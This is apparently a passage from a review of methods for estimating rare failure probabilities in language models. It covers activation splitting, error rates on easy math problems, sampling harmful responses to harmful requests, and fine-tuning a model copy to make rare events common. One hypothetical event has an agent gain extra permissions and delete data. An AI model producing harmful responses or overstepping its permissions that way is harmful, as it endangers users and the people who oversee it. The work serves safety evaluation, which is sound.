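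In practice, testers don't have the true probabilities needed to fit such a formula. Parulekar and Liu raised this objection in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) and scored unadjusted estimates with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. The importance samplers often found no input that produced the rarest targets, so they returned zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities.

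Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to activations. A final-layer activation in these models is a list of 512 numbers that a sampler can change by small amounts, whereas an input can change only by whole tokens. Each activation also determines a graded score, which is the target token's score minus the best competing token's score. The method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to ordinary activations, draws samples from it, and splits them level by level until the target token has the highest score.

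Importance weights do not correct for errors in the fitted distribution, so those errors bias the estimate. The same happens when a tester takes μ from a learned predictor. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to the mismatch between the fitted distribution and the true one. The sampler can also generate activations that no real input would produce.

Which method did better depended on the loss. Splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition on all three models under squared logarithmic error, which penalises estimates ten times too high and ten times too low equally. The order reversed under the Itakura–Saito loss, because that loss penalises overestimates only lightly. Part of the measured error for the rarest targets comes from the reference values. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a typical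 error of 48%.

### Error rates on easy benchmarks

The cross-entropy method can also measure how often a model gets easy questions wrong. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with school mathematics problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% correct, or one error in 100,000. Each problem had about 100,000 possible versions, with different names and numbers. For each version, they took a majority vote over several answers from the same model, so μ is the error rate of the vote.

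The errors were very unevenly spread. In one problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one example, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A proposal that picks such values more often finds many more errors. Kim and colleagues gave each blank in the problem its own distribution, fitted the distributions to weighted errors, and mixed in 10% to 50% ordinary questions to limit the weights.

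The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem with votes over 16 answers. With votes over four answers, the saving for the same model and problem was only 1.06-fold, because a smaller vote leaves more scattered errors that no proposal can target. Savings were below tenfold in about nine in ten of the reported settings. These figures include the questions used to train the proposal, and count each question once regardless of how many answers go into the vote.

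The measurements can distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b had an error rate of 0.025% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an error rate of 0.061%. The lower rate is still about 25 times the 0.001% that five nines allows. The method starts from ordinary questions and learns only from errors, so plain sampling must find some errors before it can begin. Where a model made no errors in a million draws, Kim and colleagues could report only an upper limit of 0.00053%, calculated by plain counting. The draws reused a stored pool of answers, so that limit is less certain than one based on a million fresh answers.

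### Rare responses to one prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied randomness in the output in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token, but when they sampled 10,000 responses per request from the same model, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response.

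To estimate how often this happens for a given request, they sample from a modified version of the model that is more likely to respond harmfully, and weight each response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the modified one. Sampling can switch to the original model after a set number of tokens, so each later token contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weight. This resembles Feng and colleagues' method of altering traffic only at critical moments.

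Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match plain Monte Carlo with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The evidence is weak for probabilities that low, because their reference values come from 10,000 ordinary responses per request. A request with a harmful-response rate of 10⁻⁴ would produce about one harmful response in that reference sample, and often none. Another model classified the responses as harmful or harmless, so its errors also affect the estimates. The researchers also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one request may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

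### A copy of the model as the proposal

Building a proposal from examples of failure is difficult when failures occur once in a hundred million responses. Iterative Unalignment, a method Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, needs no such examples. Its proposal is a copy of the model with slightly adjusted parameters. Both the copy and the original give a probability for every next token, so the tester can calculate the importance weight of any response exactly.

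Training has to make the event more common before it has ever occurred. For this, Yang and colleagues use a surrogate, a differentiable stand-in for the event. Suppose the event is that a particular token z appears somewhere in a response of L tokens. The surrogate is the average log-probability of z over all the positions:

S(y) = (1/L) Σ log q(z | text before position t).

A response that doesn't contain z still has a value of S, and the gradient of S shows how to change the parameters to make z more likely. Because of the logarithm, doubling the probability of z increases the reward by the same amount whether the probability starts at 10⁻¹⁰ or at 10⁻⁴.

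The surrogate can be broader than the event. If the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, a surrogate could reward any delete command. The proposal would waste some samples on runs where the agent never gained the permissions, but the event's exact definition would exclude those runs from the count. A surrogate that is too narrow is worse, because it can make some failures so rare under the proposal that their weights become very large.

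Left alone, the surrogate would push the copy into repeating z in unnatural sentences. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty,

average of [S(y) − λ · R(y)],

where R(y) adds up, over the positions in the response, the KL divergence from the copy's next-token distribution to the original's. In the simplest case the response is a single token, and z has an ordinary probability of 10⁻⁹. The best copy then gives z a probability of 0.6% if λ is 10, 5.6% if λ is 1, and 48% if λ is 0.1. All the other tokens keep their ordinary proportions.

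This KL divergence is the reverse of the mass-covering one, and it can stay small when the proposal misses a type of failure. Yang and colleagues chose it because they could measure it reliably. The mass-covering version performed poorly in their tests, and it needs samples from the original model, which almost never contain the event. They also tried a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is the distortion term in their variance formula, but the weights then varied over many more orders of magnitude.

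### Adjusting the penalty during training

No fixed λ worked well throughout. When the penalty was too weak, the copy concentrated on a few ways of producing the event and the estimates came out far too low. When the penalty was too strong, the event remained too rare to sample.

The program therefore adjusts λ after each batch of 128 responses, using the effective sample size as a fraction of the batch. While fewer than 10% of responses contain the event, it uses the weights of all the responses and aims for a fraction of 0.005. After that, it uses only the responses with the event and aims for 0.1. The update is

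λ ← λ · exp[0.01 · (target − observed fraction)],

with a minimum of 0.1. If a few responses carry most of the weight, the observed fraction falls below the target and the penalty grows. The program can't react to ways of failing that no batch has contained, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

After 300 batches, the program stops updating the parameters. It then draws fresh responses from the copy, checks each for the event itself, and averages the weights of those that contain it. The estimate does not use the surrogate or the penalty.

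### Events with known probabilities

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The prompts were "Once upon a time" and "Tell me a story". For 246 events, the criterion was whether one particular token appeared. The others involved three tokens, or a classifier that scored the response as profane. Only single-token events had probabilities below 10⁻⁶, and the rarest had a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹.

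Counting occurrences could not have supplied the true values. To measure the rarest event to within 1.3%, a tester would need about five trillion ordinary responses. Yang and colleagues needed only 1,024,000, because they recorded the probability of the token at each step instead of waiting for it to appear. For one ordinary response, they add up

Σ p(z | text before position t),

stopping once z has appeared. Each term is the chance that z appears for the first time at that position. A response can contain z for the first time at only one position, so the average of this sum is exactly μ. If z has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten steps, for example, a single response that never contains z contributes 10⁻⁹. The same set of responses gives a reference value for every token in the vocabulary.

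The calculation is efficient enough that these events don't need a learned proposal. Based on the published error of 0.74% for GPT-2's rarest 50-token event, 128 ordinary responses would give a typical error of about 66%. The token events are useful as a test because their answers are known. The learned method would be worth using on events that have no such formula.

### Why they reject mean squared error

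A common way to compare estimators is to average the squared relative error, (μ̂/μ − 1)², over repeated experiments. This measure gives little weight to underestimates. An estimate of zero has an error of 1, while estimates of 10μ and 100μ have errors of 81 and 9,801.

The measured average is also unreliable, because it can look good until a rare, enormous overestimate occurs. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the token with the worst estimates had the largest apparent improvement in mean squared error.

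They use the quantile log error instead. The error of one estimate is |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)|, so an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both have an error of 1. An estimate of zero has an infinite error. They repeat the estimate many times and report the value that 95% of the errors don't exceed.

This measure works well for telling 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻⁶, but it is coarse. A proposal that missed half of all failures would have an error of only 0.3, and one that missed 85% would still be below 1, so a low error doesn't mean that a proposal covers every way of failing. The measure also ignores the worst 5% of estimates.

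### Savings and accuracy

For the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the average quantile log error was 1.2 with 128 responses per estimate, meaning that 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value. Plain Monte Carlo with 128 responses would almost always return zero.

The table shows how many responses each method needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten. Each row averages ten GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and the last column compares computing time, including training.

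| Length of response | Plain Monte Carlo | Learned proposal | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| 30 tokens | 77 million | 255 | 1,660 times |
| 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |

For 50 tokens, the computing time fell from about 25 days to 37 minutes. As the accuracy requirement tightened from a factor of ten to a factor of about three, the saving in responses shrank, but the average saving in computing time stayed above 800-fold. Yang and colleagues didn't test tighter requirements, because plain Monte Carlo would have needed too many responses. The factor-of-ten requirement is easy to meet, and plain Monte Carlo does so after about 3/μ responses.

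On GPT-2 with ten-token responses, training takes as long as generating about 46,000 ordinary responses, so at this accuracy the method saves time only for events whose probability μ is below roughly 6 × 10⁻⁵.

Other ways of building a proposal did much worse with the same surrogate. Versions of the cross-entropy method gave no measurable saving on the 50-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. A Markov chain that rewrote the ends of responses found no events in the three tests with probabilities below 10⁻⁵, even with 38% more computing time than the new method used for a complete estimate.

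### Larger models, longer responses and harder events

The savings were smaller on events that needed three tokens. When "the", "was" and "connect" had to appear in that order, the learned proposal needed about 2,100 times fewer responses than plain Monte Carlo, but only 35 times less computing time once training was included. When the tokens could appear in any order, the saving in computing time was 11-fold, because the proposal had to cover all six orders.

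Gemma-2 needed about four times as many responses as GPT-2 for ten-token events of similar rarity, and its training took 45 minutes instead of under four. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary of 256,000 tokens may be part of the reason. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the longest responses had 50 tokens. An agent working on a real task may produce many thousands of tokens, and each one multiplies the weight by another factor.

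Every test also used a surrogate closely matched to its event. In a small trial with a proposal trained to produce "connect", the error rose when the event also required other tokens or could occur with other tokens instead. For a failure such as deleting important data, someone would have to find a suitable surrogate without knowing all the ways the failure can happen. The resulting estimate would also be difficult to check, since the first-appearance formula works only for events defined by tokens.

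*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026) avoids training a proposal. It samples from the original model and, during generation, shifts more of the sampling budget to informative partial responses. Such methods must still judge which partial responses are worth continuing. Yang and colleagues had tried a related approach that scored partial responses by looking two tokens ahead. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was on average slightly less efficient than plain Monte Carlo because the samples concentrated on a few high-scoring partial responses.
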